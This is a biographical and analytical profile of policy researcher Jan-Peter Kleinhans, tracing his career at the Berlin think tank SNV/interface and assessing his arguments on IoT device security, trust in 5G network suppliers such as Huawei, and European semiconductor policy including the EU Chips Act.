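# Jan-Peter Kleinhans: his work on device security, 5G and semiconductor policy

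## Education, posts and public roles

Jan-Peter Kleinhans is a German technology-policy researcher who worked for about ten years at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin think tank renamed interface in 2024. He first studied why internet-connected devices such as routers and door locks are so often insecure. Around 2018 he turned to how far governments can trust the companies that supply 5G mobile networks, and from about 2020 he worked on semiconductors. His readers are mostly officials, legislators and other policy researchers. He has appeared as an expert before parliamentary committees in Germany and the Netherlands and a commission of the US Congress. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy*, a critique of the EU's main chip law published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, cites his work.

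### Studies and the think tank

Kleinhans holds a bachelor's degree in business informatics from Darmstadt University of Technology and a master's degree in communication theory from Uppsala University in Sweden. These details come from *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, a speaker biography from the electronics-manufacturing trade fair productronica. Other biographies give his subjects but not his degrees. He came to semiconductors late, through work on network security.

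Kleinhans joined SNV in 2014. Its founders had set it up in 2008, after the financial crisis, to get government, business, academia and civil society working together. According to interface's *About us*, it turned to technology only in 2015, but when interface (2024) announced the new name, it dated the team's work on technology policy from 2014. On either date, Kleinhans was there near the start of that work. The think tank said it changed its name because it was working more outside Germany and wanted a word that an international audience could pronounce.

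Interface is a registered non-profit association funded mostly by grants. Its *Financial Transparency* puts its 2024 income at €1.86 million, with 72% from charitable foundations, 19% from public grants and 1% from corporate donations. It generally takes no money from companies that its work directly affects, but this rule does not cover governments, which also have interests in chips. Kleinhans (2024), in *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, acknowledged the Dutch foreign ministry and the Mercator Foundation as supporters of the chip programme. The think tank's accounts for that year also list €46,000 from the Korea Foundation, a South Korean public-diplomacy body. The Netherlands and South Korea both have large chip industries. Interface's stated policy is that funders have no influence over topics, methods or positions, but its funding sources are still relevant when weighing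 Kleinhans's advice on chips.

### From connected devices to 5G

At SNV, Kleinhans directed a project on IT security in the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday devices connected to the internet. According to his interface staff profile, *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, the project aimed to understand why the market fails to produce devices that consumers can trust. It also examined whether technical standards, certification and market surveillance (checks by public authorities on products already on sale) could give manufacturers an economic incentive to make devices more trustworthy. In 2016 he was also a fellow of the Transatlantic Digital Debates, a German-American exchange programme on digital policy.

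He also wrote for a general audience. NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *KLEINHANS Jan-Peter*, a biography from his years as IoT project director, lists articles in two national dailies, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and on ZEIT Online, the website of a national weekly. It gives the security of digital infrastructure, especially 5G, as a second focus of his work. This fitted with his work on device security, since 5G would connect many of the devices he had been studying.

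Interface dates his work on mobile network security to 2018–2020. It dealt mainly with 5G and with whether the companies that sell network equipment could be trusted, which in Europe was largely a question about the Chinese supplier Huawei. The work also brought him his first audiences in foreign and security policy, as he presented it to the foreign affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament; the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from the alliance's member countries; and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. He had given all three presentations by 18 October 2019, when the online magazine ChinaFile last updated a biography that lists them. ChinaFile also published "The Future of Huawei in Europe" that day, a group conversation to which Kleinhans contributed. The European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency had released their risk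 assessment of Europe's 5G networks on 9 October.

### The move to chips

His move to semiconductors is usually dated to 2020, which is correct for his job title. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) lists him in its biography as head of SNV's "Technology and Geopolitics" area since 2020. His interface profile has nearly the same sentence, with "Global Chip Dynamics" in place of the older name, so he held one post in a programme that was renamed.

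Kleinhans was working on semiconductors before his job title reflected it. In his October 2019 ChinaFile biography he is still director of the IoT project, but his work already "focuses on the intersection of global semiconductor supply chains, IT security, and geopolitics". That fits his own account, in which his 5G work led him to see the strategic importance of chips. Because a mobile network is only as independent as its components, asking who builds it leads fairly quickly to asking who makes its chips.

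By mid-2020 he was publishing on chips under his own name. His South China Morning Post author page lists an opinion piece of 2 June 2020 on how Covid-19 was changing the geopolitics of semiconductor supply chains. The page also describes him as leading SNV's work on the geopolitics of technology, but newspapers revise author pages, so he may not yet have held that role when the article appeared.

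The timing helped Kleinhans. The European Commission's new industrial strategy of March 2020 did not mention semiconductors, as he later pointed out, and the global chip shortage had not yet begun. When carmakers started losing production because they lacked chips, and governments began asking how the industry worked, SNV already had Kleinhans, who had worked on the subject since at least the previous autumn.

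His title continued to vary slightly. *Roundtable discussion “European Chips Act”* (Kleinhans, 2022), a written statement for Dutch legislators in May 2022, lists him as "Director Semiconductors and Geopolitics". *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Kleinhans, 2022), from four weeks later, lists him as "Director of Technology and Geopolitics". There is no sign that he changed jobs between the two.

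### Co-authors

Kleinhans co-wrote most of his chip papers, and his co-authors usually varied with the subject. His first long publication in the field, *The Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2020), written with Nurzat Baisakova, was a technology primer for policymakers. It covered the value chain, the steps and suppliers that turn a chip design into a finished chip.

Julia Christina Hess, who joined SNV in 2019 to work on artificial intelligence and foreign policy, became his most frequent co-author. Together they published a study of the chip shortages in 2021, three papers in 2022 on what governments can usefully do in the value chain, and *Chip Diplomacy*, a comparison of international technology partnerships, in October 2023.

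Other colleagues joined them for one or two papers each. Wiebke Denkena worked with Kleinhans and Hess on the first paper in the 2022 series. *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* examined the difficulties governments face in monitoring chip supply and predicting shortages. Denkena and Pegah Maham co-wrote an April 2023 data study on who funds semiconductor startups around the world. Two months later, Laurenz Hemmen joined Kleinhans and Hess for a paper on who is developing the chips of the future.

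Kleinhans's co-author on China was John Lee. Between January 2022 and January 2023, they wrote about Europe's dependence on Chinese chip manufacturing, China's digital power and what it means for the EU, and the growth of Chinese chip design. They also wrote the baseline report of the China Semiconductor Observatory, a project Kleinhans co-led.

In 2024 he worked with Reva Goujon and Laura Gormley on *Thin Ice*, a paper for the US research firm Rhodium Group about how the US government might regulate older types of chip from China. Interface's 2024 accounts show €39,000 in fees from "Rhodium Consultancy" for the chip programme, probably for work on that paper.

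### Hearings in 2022

His public career was busiest in the spring of 2022, three months after the European Commission proposed the EU Chips Act. The Act supports chip research and new factories in Europe and gives the Commission tools for dealing with shortages. The Dutch parliament's committee on economic affairs and climate policy invited him to its 11 May roundtable on the proposal. In *Roundtable Discussion at the Dutch Parliamentary Committee on Economic Affairs*, Kleinhans (2022) criticised several parts of the proposal, including the plan for monitoring supply chains.

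On 9 June he testified before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security consequences of trade with China. The hearing was on competition between the two countries in global supply chains. The commission had sent questions in advance, asking for an overview of the semiconductor supply chain, each country's strengths and the chokepoints each faced. Chokepoints are steps that so few suppliers control that losing them stops everyone downstream. He had not appeared there before, according to *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, the biography the commission prepared for the hearing.

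Kleinhans received the Dutch and American invitations, like the earlier ones in Berlin and at NATO, as an outside expert rather than a standing adviser. They are good evidence that legislators wanted to hear his analysis, but they don't show whether anyone acted on it, a question that has come up over the Chips Act in particular.

### Did his work inform the EU Chips Act?

According to Kleinhans's productronica biography, his work "informed the EU Chips Act as well as several European governments". Speakers or their employers usually supply such texts, so this is probably SNV's own description.

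If "informed" means only that some of the people dealing with the law had been given Kleinhans's analysis, the record supports the claim, at least for the Dutch committee. He was publishing on European chip policy well before the Commission proposed the law in February 2022. In April 2021, for instance, he published a paper against building a factory in Europe for the most advanced chips. During negotiations over the law, he presented his objections to Dutch legislators in person, and he and Hess published a series of papers on its individual provisions.

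It is much harder to show that he influenced the text, and his own history of the law is evidence against it. Kleinhans wrote in 2024 that a single department of the Commission, under the commissioner Thierry Breton, drafted most of the Act with unusually little involvement from other departments. He judged that the version that came into force in September 2023 had few if any substantial changes. It still aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20%, a target he thought was a poor guide to policy. It also kept the emergency powers for shortages, such as common purchasing and priority orders, that he and Hess had found neither effective nor efficient.

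One provision does match his advice. In *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #2*, Hess and Kleinhans (2022) recommended that governments map the value chain over the long term, and the final Act includes a strategic mapping of the sector. The paper came out in July 2022, early enough for the drafters to use it. But the match is weak evidence of influence because they could have got the idea elsewhere, and no legislator or Commission official is on record as crediting the paper.

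The clearest sign that outside specialists use Kleinhans's work is a citation by Bruegel. It cites his 2024 paper, alongside work by other researchers, for the point that the EU Chips Act's measures to expand supply do not always fit what European industry buys. The Act was already in force by then, and Kleinhans was cited as a critic of it. He had also criticised the Commission's proposal for the Act. In the abstract for *The EU Chips Act and US export controls*, a talk at a university in Nordhausen, he described the proposal as "a collection of initiatives across the value chain with no clear goal", which suggests that he did not help to shape it.

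### Press work and departure

The chip shortage also made him a source for journalists. Table.Media, a professional news service, published the portrait *Jan-Peter Kleinhans* (2021) in August of that year under the headline "A fab is not yet a strategy". A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The portrait opens with his estimate that his office contained 150 to 200 chips, in screens, chargers, lamps and keyboards, with about 30 in his smartphone. He also wrote for TechNode, a news site on China's technology industry.

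Kleinhans was still at interface on 30 July 2024, when it published *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*. The original document lists him as "Lead Global Chip Dynamics", with a staff email address, but the web version now lists him as a "Former Team Member". A version of the programme's page, interface's *Global Chip Dynamics*, has its newest entry from 3 September 2024 and lists only Hess as an expert, which suggests that Kleinhans left soon after the paper was published. Interface's pages give neither a leaving date nor a later employer.

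Hess took over the programme. According to interface's *Julia Christina Hess*, she now leads its semiconductor work, which covers both Europe's strategic position and the environmental harm from making chips, including greenhouse gas emissions.

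## Why insecure devices and untrusted network suppliers need public rules

Kleinhans's first position at SNV was that the market will not produce secure consumer devices unless the state changes manufacturers' incentives. He made the case in three papers between November 2016 and December 2017. The first, *IT-Sicherheit im Internet der Dinge* (Kleinhans, 2016), came out just after a series of attacks by botnets, networks of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. Attackers using malware called Mirai had flooded the US infrastructure company Dyn with traffic, which cut off Twitter, Netflix and Spotify in parts of the United States for hours. Much of the traffic came from more than 100,000 surveillance cameras made by two manufacturers. Mirai used a crude method, trying a list of about 60 standard logins on one device after another.

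### Who pays for security and who bears the damage

Someone buying a home router can look up its Wi-Fi range in a product test, but they can't tell how carefully the manufacturer wrote the software or whether it will fix flaws found later, and the testers usually can't either. In *Internet of Insecure Things*, Kleinhans (2017) described the resulting cycle, in which security plays no part in the purchase, so nobody pays for it and manufacturers invest in features that sell.

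Security is also expensive because the work continues after the sale. OpenSSL, a software library that many devices use for encryption, received a new version in August 2016 and six security updates to that version by the end of May 2017. A manufacturer that had built that version into a router needed to update the router six times to keep this one component current. Companies that make fridges and washing machines know how to make a product physically safe before it leaves the factory, but many have never maintained software for ten years.

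Most of the damage from hijacked devices falls on the websites and companies that botnets attack. Manufacturers usually supply their software "as is", without a warranty, so they are rarely liable for its faults. The owner of a hijacked router may never notice, because the router still works. Kleinhans cites an estimate that Mirai caused $110 million in economic damage, none of which fell on the manufacturers or owners of the 600,000 devices involved. He compares this to air pollution, where neither the factory nor its customers pay for the harm.

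The harm to outsiders is the stronger reason for compulsory rules. Providing information might be enough if buyers lacked nothing else, but even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay extra for a router that won't be used to attack strangers. The argument is weaker for a smart door lock, because its owner suffers directly if it fails and would probably pay for a better one if they could recognise it.

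### Minimum standards

In the second paper, *Strategische IT-Sicherheitspolitik für das Internet der Dinge* (Kleinhans, 2017), he proposed minimum requirements that a device would have to meet before anyone could sell it in the EU. He modelled them on the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU safety rules.

He suggested starting with routers. Germany's federal IT security office, the BSI, had already published a test plan for them, and households increasingly relied on them for emergency calls. Under his proposal, the maker of a cheap router would have to provide security updates throughout the two-year statutory warranty, fix any flaw within 90 days of its discovery and run a contact point for reporting problems. The aim was to end the fully automated infection of carelessly made devices, so that building huge botnets would no longer pay. The rules would not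 stop a determined attacker with plenty of resources.

Kleinhans saw two difficulties with standards. Requirements are harder to agree on when they cover a wider range of products, which is another reason to begin with one type. Two years of updates is also far too short for an appliance that stays in use for 10 or 15. He listed three ways of dealing with older devices: publishing the source code so that others can maintain it, disconnecting the device from the internet, or handing the software to a company that specialises in old products. He didn't choose between them, and left regulators to balance the interests of consumers, manufacturers and the environment.

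### Certification

Someone also has to check whether the router meets the standard. Kleinhans thought existing certification schemes were unfit for this, especially Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT security. They are slow and expensive, and they assess a product at a single moment. They can also make security worse, because a manufacturer that has obtained a certificate may avoid updating the software for fear of losing it.

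He was willing to accept the manufacturer's own binding declaration for cheaper devices such as basic routers. He admitted that this was much weaker than an independent test, but it would give the authorities grounds to hold the manufacturer liable if the declaration was false. When outside assessors tested products, he wanted the effort to match the product's price, lifetime and potential for physical harm. He also wanted certificates to be easy to revoke, and licences to test simple devices to be easy for independent security researchers to get.

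His criteria for how much testing a product needs don't fit well with his own account of the problem. For example, he says a connected oven needs a more thorough assessment than a surveillance camera because a hacked oven could burn down a flat, but cameras supplied much of the traffic in the Dyn attack. His criteria of price, lifetime and physical danger mainly measure the risk to the owner, so the cheap, harmless-looking devices that make up botnets would get a low rating.

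### Market surveillance

Kleinhans considered market surveillance essential. A laboratory can test a router's current software, but it can't test whether the manufacturer will keep a promise to provide updates for two years. An authority has to track that during those two years.

He proposed a public database, which buyers could reach through a QR code on the product. It would list the contact for reporting flaws, the history of updates, known vulnerabilities and the date support ends. A researcher who found a flaw in the router could report it to the listed contact, and the report would automatically trigger further action. An authority could check the database to see whether an update had followed and, if not, withdraw the certificate.

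Flaws are harder to fix when the company selling a device didn't make it. TVT, a maker of video recorders, sold the same product to more than 70 companies, which put their own names on it. All of them would have had to pass TVT's update on to their customers to fix one flaw. Kleinhans therefore wanted distributors to run contact points too, and suggested letting customers return a device if nobody repaired a known flaw in time. He doubted that returns would do much about botnets, since people don't return a router that seems to work. His papers give no estimate of how many staff the authorities would need, although his whole scheme depends on them.

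### The case for voluntary labels

The German government's 2016 cybersecurity strategy favoured a quality seal for IT security. The case for a seal is that manufacturers can't compete on security if it is invisible to buyers. A trustworthy label would let buyers see it and reward careful companies, without keeping anyone out of the market or burdening small firms with new legal duties.

Kleinhans made part of this case himself in November 2016, when he recommended a seal in addition to a minimum standard. By March 2017 he had turned against the idea, arguing that a seal treats security as optional when it should be a basic requirement. Buyers might ignore the seal, he wrote, and it could take years to earn a reputation. If a state seal did succeed, it would attract private imitations until nobody knew which to trust, as had happened with food and textiles. That December he was less critical,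 calling labels an important step that might still fail to make manufacturers bear the costs that insecure devices impose on others.

That last point is his best reply, because it holds even if the label works perfectly. His other objections are predictions about how shoppers behave, and he offers no data on people buying connected devices.

He shared some of the worry about heavy regulation. He supported making manufacturers liable for faulty software in principle, but not as a first step. It was unclear how courts would put a price on the damage, or who would be responsible for open-source software, which has no single manufacturer. Large companies could also use certification to escape liability more easily than small ones.

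### What EU law now requires

The EU has since chosen compulsory rules. Since August 2025, its Radio Equipment Directive has required makers of internet-connected wireless devices to ensure that these devices don't harm networks or misuse network resources, as a home router does when it joins a botnet. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, extends security duties to almost all products with digital elements.

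As of December 2026, only some of the Act applies. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. This reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

From then on, the maker of a new router will have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, rather than the two Kleinhans proposed, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. The Act requires manufacturers to provide a contact point and to fix flaws "without delay", whereas Kleinhans proposed a 90-day limit. It classes routers as "important" products, so a manufacturer can assess its own router only if it follows recognised European standards, and otherwise needs an outside assessor. Market surveillance authorities can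 order unsafe products off the market.

The Act is close to what Kleinhans wanted, but this evidence doesn't justify giving him much credit, because the Commission was already working on minimum requirements when he wrote. It is too early to say whether the rules make devices safer. Alongside the Act, Germany has kept a voluntary label, which the BSI first offered for routers and email services.

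The EU has also extended product liability to software, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under the new directive, so a company whose website goes down in a botnet attack can't use it. Protection against the harm to outsiders that most concerned Kleinhans therefore still depends largely on the security rules.

### Secure networks and trusted suppliers

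Kleinhans brought the same doubts about testing to his work on 5G. A few companies make the main equipment for mobile networks, including Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. European governments had to decide whether to let the Chinese firms supply infrastructure that factories and transport might soon depend on. Kleinhans (2019), writing in the German foreign-policy magazine Internationale Politik, argued that the debate confused the security and trustworthiness of the networks with Europe's long-term technological dependence on China.

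His first long paper on the subject, *5G vs. National Security* (Kleinhans, 2019), appeared that February with research funding from the German foreign office. It divides network security into four levels: the technical standards that international bodies write, the equipment that suppliers build to those standards, the way network operators configure that equipment, and the way they run it daily. A flaw can enter at any level, whoever the supplier is. Certification mainly checks the supplier's work, so it misses a badly configured network or careless maintenance.

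Testing also cannot prove that equipment contains no hidden means of access, or "backdoor". Modern network equipment runs on millions of lines of code. Even if inspectors found nothing in the source code, someone could add a backdoor when converting that code into the program that runs on the machine.

In December, *Whom to trust in a 5G world?* (Kleinhans, 2019) distinguished the trustworthiness of suppliers more clearly from technical security. Operators often give suppliers remote access to their networks for updates and repairs, and some pay them to run the network. A supplier with that access could sabotage the network without exploiting any flaw. Operators can restrict and record the access, but inspecting the equipment wouldn't prevent this kind of sabotage. It therefore matters whether the supplier's government could force it to sabotage the network, and whether the supplier could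 refuse.

Kleinhans thought trusting Huawei meant trusting China. He acknowledged that American intelligence had abused equipment too. The Snowden documents showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted shipments of network devices and installed its own software on them. But US companies could challenge their government in court, as Apple did over access to customer data, and the press and Congress could push for reform. He thought it highly unlikely that Huawei or ZTE would take the Chinese government to court.

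### What he advised on Huawei

Even so, Kleinhans advised in February 2019 that governments should exclude foreign suppliers only as a last resort. A ban could delay 5G by several years, raise its price and provoke Chinese retaliation. He also doubted that it would do much against industrial espionage. The Chinese hacking groups he reviewed had broken into companies through deceptive emails and IT service providers, and he found no sign that successful groups had used mobile networks. That is reasonable evidence about espionage but not much evidence about sabotage, which a state might save for a crisis.

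He pointed to the United Kingdom as a model for managing the risk. British authorities examined Huawei's equipment at a dedicated centre and limited how operators could use it. For example, Huawei could not connect directly to a mobile base station and had to carry out maintenance through the operator.

His December recommendations went further:

- Governments should look at the suppliers of all national operators together, so that no region depends on one company's equipment.
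- If an attack shuts down one operator's network, its customers should be able to switch to another's.
- The EU should support new suppliers and require equipment from different companies to work together.
- It should also adopt criteria for judging suppliers, including the laws of their home countries.

Kleinhans warned against relying on the distinction between the "core" of a network, which manages it, and the radio equipment at its edge. Many governments hoped to exclude Chinese firms only from the core, but 5G was turning the functions of both parts into software that could run on general-purpose hardware.

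The US government disagreed with him most strongly and pressed its allies to exclude Huawei. King's College London's *Towards a common 5G strategy* traces the American security concerns to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires private companies to assist the state. It also attributes Huawei's low prices to state subsidies. Kleinhans accepted much of this, including that Chinese suppliers had unfair advantages, but he disagreed about the remedy. In *Europe's 5G challenge and why there is no easy way out* (Kleinhans, 2019), he complained that an American agenda was driving the European debate.

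The trade-policy think tank ECIPE argued in an article for Encompass that tests can verify security but not trust, whereas Kleinhans thought they could not fully verify security either. Mitchell (2020), in *Who Needs Trust for 5G?*, asked who needs to trust the equipment, and for what, using the internet as a comparison. That question matters because encryption can protect the content of messages on an untrusted network, but it can't keep the network running if the supplier shuts it down.

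European think tanks were often closer to Kleinhans's position. *5G and the US–China Tech Rivalry*, published by the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, also called for a common European strategy with objective criteria. The weakness in Kleinhans's proposal is that he never drew up the criteria. He wanted them to be transparent, verifiable and enforceable, but the decisive question is whether a government would one day coerce a company, and any answer is a political judgment that is hard to verify.

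Governments have since moved towards exclusion. Germany decided in October 2019 not to ban Huawei, according to ChinaFile's *The Future of Huawei in Europe*. In 2024, however, it agreed with operators that they would remove critical Chinese components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the network by the end of 2029. The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers but left the decisions to member states. In January 2026 the Commission proposed making it compulsory to remove these suppliers from mobile networks. In July 2020 the UK abandoned the approach Kleinhans admired and ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027, after US restrictions on the company's chip supply left British officials unable to vouch for its future equipment.

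### From networks to chips

Kleinhans expected the argument over Huawei to recur in other industries. In his statement to the Bundestag, he called 5G "only the beginning" and asked for a sector-by-sector study of Europe's dependence on foreign equipment. He said the study should identify the technologies and positions in the supply chain that Europe needed to hold.

His February 2019 paper already gave some of the reasons for studying chips. China had spent more on imported semiconductors than on crude oil since 2014, and its own chip industry was not yet competitive. When the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE in 2018, the company came close to bankruptcy within months. ZTE, which Europeans feared depending on, itself relied on foreign components. This fits his own account that 5G led him to work on chips.

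## Europe should build on its strengths in chips, not copy Asian factories

Like ZTE, every country with a chip industry depends on foreign suppliers for some part of production. *The global semiconductor value chain* (Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2020) explained this to policymakers by naming the companies and countries that dominate each step. Kleinhans opened his 2022 testimony to the US commission with an updated version of this analysis, and most of his advice to Europe on chips follows from it.

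### How companies make a chip

Design comes first and adds about half of a chip's value. Engineers need special software, nearly all of it from three companies based in the United States, and they often license ready-made blocks for standard functions such as USB.

The next step is front-end manufacturing, in which machines in a fab build the circuits on a silicon wafer. As of 2022, according to Kleinhans, this took more than 1,000 process steps over more than 12 weeks, and a fab needed around 300 chemicals and over 50 types of equipment. A new fab for 3-nanometre chips cost more than $20 billion, over 70% of it for equipment. The nanometre figure is now a marketing label for a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer generations have smaller numbers and fit more transistors on a chip.

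In back-end manufacturing, the last step, companies cut the wafer into chips, test them and package them. This work needs more labour and earns lower margins, so American and European companies moved much of it to Asia.

Other companies supply the fabs with equipment, chemicals and wafers, and some of these markets have very few sellers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Five companies sell around 90% of the world's silicon wafers, and one of them, Siltronic, is German.

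Some chipmakers, such as Intel, design and manufacture chips. Others, such as Nvidia, only design them and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. The largest foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, had 53% of the foundry market in 2021. Changing foundries is hard because engineers design a chip for one company's manufacturing process. Moving a design from Samsung's 7-nanometre process to TSMC's, for instance, means redoing almost all of it.

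### Why a fab needs customers

Kleinhans concluded that no region can carry out every step of chip production itself. Even the United States, whose companies are strong across most of the value chain, relies on fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, and those fabs rely on American, European and Japanese equipment. This is good evidence against aiming for self-sufficiency but weaker evidence against building fabs, since a region that can't make everything may still want to make more.

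His case against simply adding fabs therefore depends on customers. A fab's owner has to use at least 80% of its capacity to earn back the cost of the equipment. By helping with that cost, subsidies can bring the break-even point forward by more than a year and lower the risk of running below capacity for a while, but they don't bring in orders.

Governments can't fill a fab with their own orders either. In the 1960s they accounted for around 30% of chip sales, but by 2022 governments and armed forces together accounted for about 1%. Kleinhans told the US commission that chipmakers were more likely to build in new places if private buyers such as carmakers asked for it and paid a premium. He thought efforts driven mainly by governments would fail in the long run.

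He gave no evidence on how large a premium buyers would accept. He also said little about using regulation to change the market, which he had supported for connected devices. A law requiring carmakers to buy critical chips from two regions would bring orders to European fabs without the state buying any chips, although car buyers would probably pay for it.

### The case against a 2-nanometre fab

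In March 2021 the European Commission set its 20% production target for 2030 and also wanted Europe to make 2-nanometre chips by then. Kleinhans (2021) replied a month later in *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe* that a 2-nanometre fab could waste billions because it would have almost no European customers.

According to a forecast he used, American companies such as Apple, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm would buy most of the output of the world's 7- and 5-nanometre fabs that year. European companies were part of a remaining group that would take only 6% of the 7-nanometre capacity and 8% of the 5-nanometre capacity. Among companies that only design chips, Europe's market share had fallen from 4% in 2010 to 2% in 2020, while the American share was 65%.

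European chipmakers had good reasons for not building the most advanced fabs. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics mainly serve carmakers and industrial companies, which need sensors, power chips and controllers. Smaller transistors barely improve a chip that drives an electric motor, so these companies invested in new materials such as silicon carbide instead. Phones and laptops benefit most from smaller transistors, but few European companies made those devices.

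Kleinhans didn't expect foreign customers to fill the gap, because TSMC and Samsung were already planning advanced fabs in the United States. An American chip designer could soon order from Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, and would have little reason to order from Europe too. A European consortium with its own process would find it even harder to attract orders, since no other fab could make a chip designed for that process.

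The argument depends heavily on this point about foreign customers. American companies buy most of the output of Asia's advanced fabs, so a fab can do well far from its customers if it offers something they can't easily get elsewhere. A European newcomer had no such advantage in 2021. That is a strong objection to the project, but it doesn't show that every fab needs local customers.

Kleinhans also argued that if relying on Taiwan and South Korea was too risky, Europe could soon buy chips from the United States. By 2024 he was warning that European chip companies were suffering from expanding US export controls. Those controls mostly restrict sales to China, not supplies to Europe, but they make it riskier for European buyers to assume that American policy will suit them.

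Kleinhans recommended that Europe invest in chip design first, and that any new fabs use processes of 14 nanometres and above. The advice on design fits poorly with building on strengths, because he called the lack of chip-design companies Europe's "Achilles heel". In 2013 and 2018 the Commission had already announced plans to strengthen design, yet Europe's market share halved over the decade. He used this history to call for serious investment, but it also gives reason to doubt that governments can create a design industry more easily than a fab.

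### What caused the chip shortages

The chip shortages that began in 2020 seemed to strengthen the case for European fabs. One forecast put the loss to carmakers in 2021 at 6.3 to 7.1 million vehicles. In *Understanding the global chip shortages*, Kleinhans and Hess (2021) found several shortages with different causes.

Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the first half of 2020 because they expected the pandemic to depress sales. Makers of laptops and other electronics, whose sales were booming, took over the capacity. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had almost no chips in stock and the average fab was about 95% full. A new chip took four to six months to make. Carmakers also had limited influence over chipmakers, since car chips made up less than 12% of the market.

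Fires at the Taiwanese supplier Unimicron reduced the supply of substrates, the base layers used in packaging many processors. Packaging companies waited 40 to 50 weeks for new machines. A winter storm in Texas shut down chip factories for weeks, and Chinese companies stockpiled chips because they feared US sanctions.

In his US testimony, Kleinhans flatly denied that dependence on Asia had caused the shortages. He was right about the car industry. A European foundry would have helped only if suppliers of car chips had already designed products for it and it had reserved capacity for them. Fabs need to run nearly full, so they are unlikely to reserve capacity in this way.

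But the denial goes further than his paper with Hess, which lists the concentration of production in a few places as one reason accidents and lockdowns did so much damage. For example, Malaysia's 2021 lockdown disrupted back-end plants that served Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics. Dependence on Asia didn't start the shortage of car chips, but it made some of the disruption worse. New front-end fabs in Europe would not have replaced the Malaysian plants, which package and test chips rather than fabricate them.

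Kleinhans and Hess put more of the responsibility on buyers. Toyota kept its factories running much longer than most competitors, apparently because it held stocks of critical chips and had close relationships with its suppliers.

### The Commission's case for fabs

The Commission had serious reasons for its policy. In May 2021 it warned that Europe depended on Asia for advanced manufacturing and on the United States for design software, and that high entry costs, trade tensions and foreign subsidies were making its supply chain more vulnerable. If a disaster or conflict cut off Taiwan's fabs, nobody could replace them for years. A European fab could be worth its cost as insurance, even if its chips were more expensive. Because Asian governments had subsidised fabs for decades and the United States was preparing to do the same, companies would probably build elsewhere if Europe offered nothing.

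A defender of the policy can also reply that supply can create demand. When TSMC started making chips for other companies, it became easier to found a company that only designed them. A region that waits for customers before building factories may end up without either. A single target also gives member states a common goal and makes progress easy to check.

Kleinhans accepted that Europe might subsidise fabs, but he thought the subsidies needed a better goal than a share of world production. In 2024 he pointed out that a memory-chip fab can't make the power chips that an electric car needs. Europe could reach 20% of world production and still lack many of the chips its industries use, and one missing chip can hold up a whole product. European fabs would also still need foreign chemicals and equipment, and would send most of their wafers to Asia for packaging.

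He also disputed a historical claim that made the target attractive. According to a 2020 report for the American chip industry, Europe had 44% of world capacity in the 1990s, and company executives cited this figure when they asked for subsidies. Kleinhans found that the report had left out smaller fabs and that Europe's share had never exceeded 15% in the previous 40 years.

These are good objections to the target, but they don't refute the argument for insurance. A fab that makes the chips European industry needs could still be worth subsidising, as Kleinhans's advice on 14-nanometre fabs implies. The disagreement is over which fabs to support and why.

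He instead recommended Japan's policy of making its companies indispensable to other countries. A Japanese state-backed fund, for instance, bought JSR, a leading maker of the light-sensitive chemicals that fabs use to print circuits. Europe could likewise protect its position in lithography machines, power chips and car chips. In *Geopolitics of the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, Kleinhans (2020) had already urged European policymakers to think about access, leverage and resilience as well as ownership. In 2024 he complained that Germany would probably give more than €20 billion to a handful of fab projects without a written strategy.

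### Monitoring and emergency powers

Under the Commission's February 2022 proposal for the Chips Act, governments would also be responsible for spotting shortages early by tracking signs such as price rises, plant closures and forecast demand. In June 2022, Kleinhans and colleagues detailed the objections he had raised in written testimony to Dutch legislators.

Companies had little reason to share confidential data, since the proposal didn't explain how chipmakers would benefit or whether the US government might see the information. When the US Department of Commerce asked for similar data in 2021, only 44 of the 164 respondents were semiconductor companies. Professional forecasts of the chip market were wrong by about 6% on average, and every firm in the comparison predicted growth for 2015, but the market shrank. The Commission also planned only nine extra full-time staff for the whole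 Act.

The staffing figure is the most damaging of these points. The forecasting record shows that total sales are hard to predict, but this matters less because an authority can notice that a fire has closed an important factory without predicting them. Kleinhans and his co-authors wanted chipmakers and their customers to do the monitoring, because only they can find substitutes, build up stocks or move production. This would rely on some of the same companies that misjudged demand in 2020, so the authors also wanted governments to push for transparency and possibly regulate.

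In *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #3*, Kleinhans and Hess (2022) examined whether governments could use proposed emergency powers to end a shortage by ordering fabs to serve critical sectors first, buying chips jointly or restricting exports. A priority order placed in January would produce chips in June at the earliest and would delay other customers' orders. Joint buying works for vaccines because countries need the same product, but a car contains roughly 1,000 chips that differ between models. Kleinhans and Hess saw only limited uses for the powers, mainly for chemicals and materials, and warned that companies might hold smaller stocks if they expected governments to rescue them.

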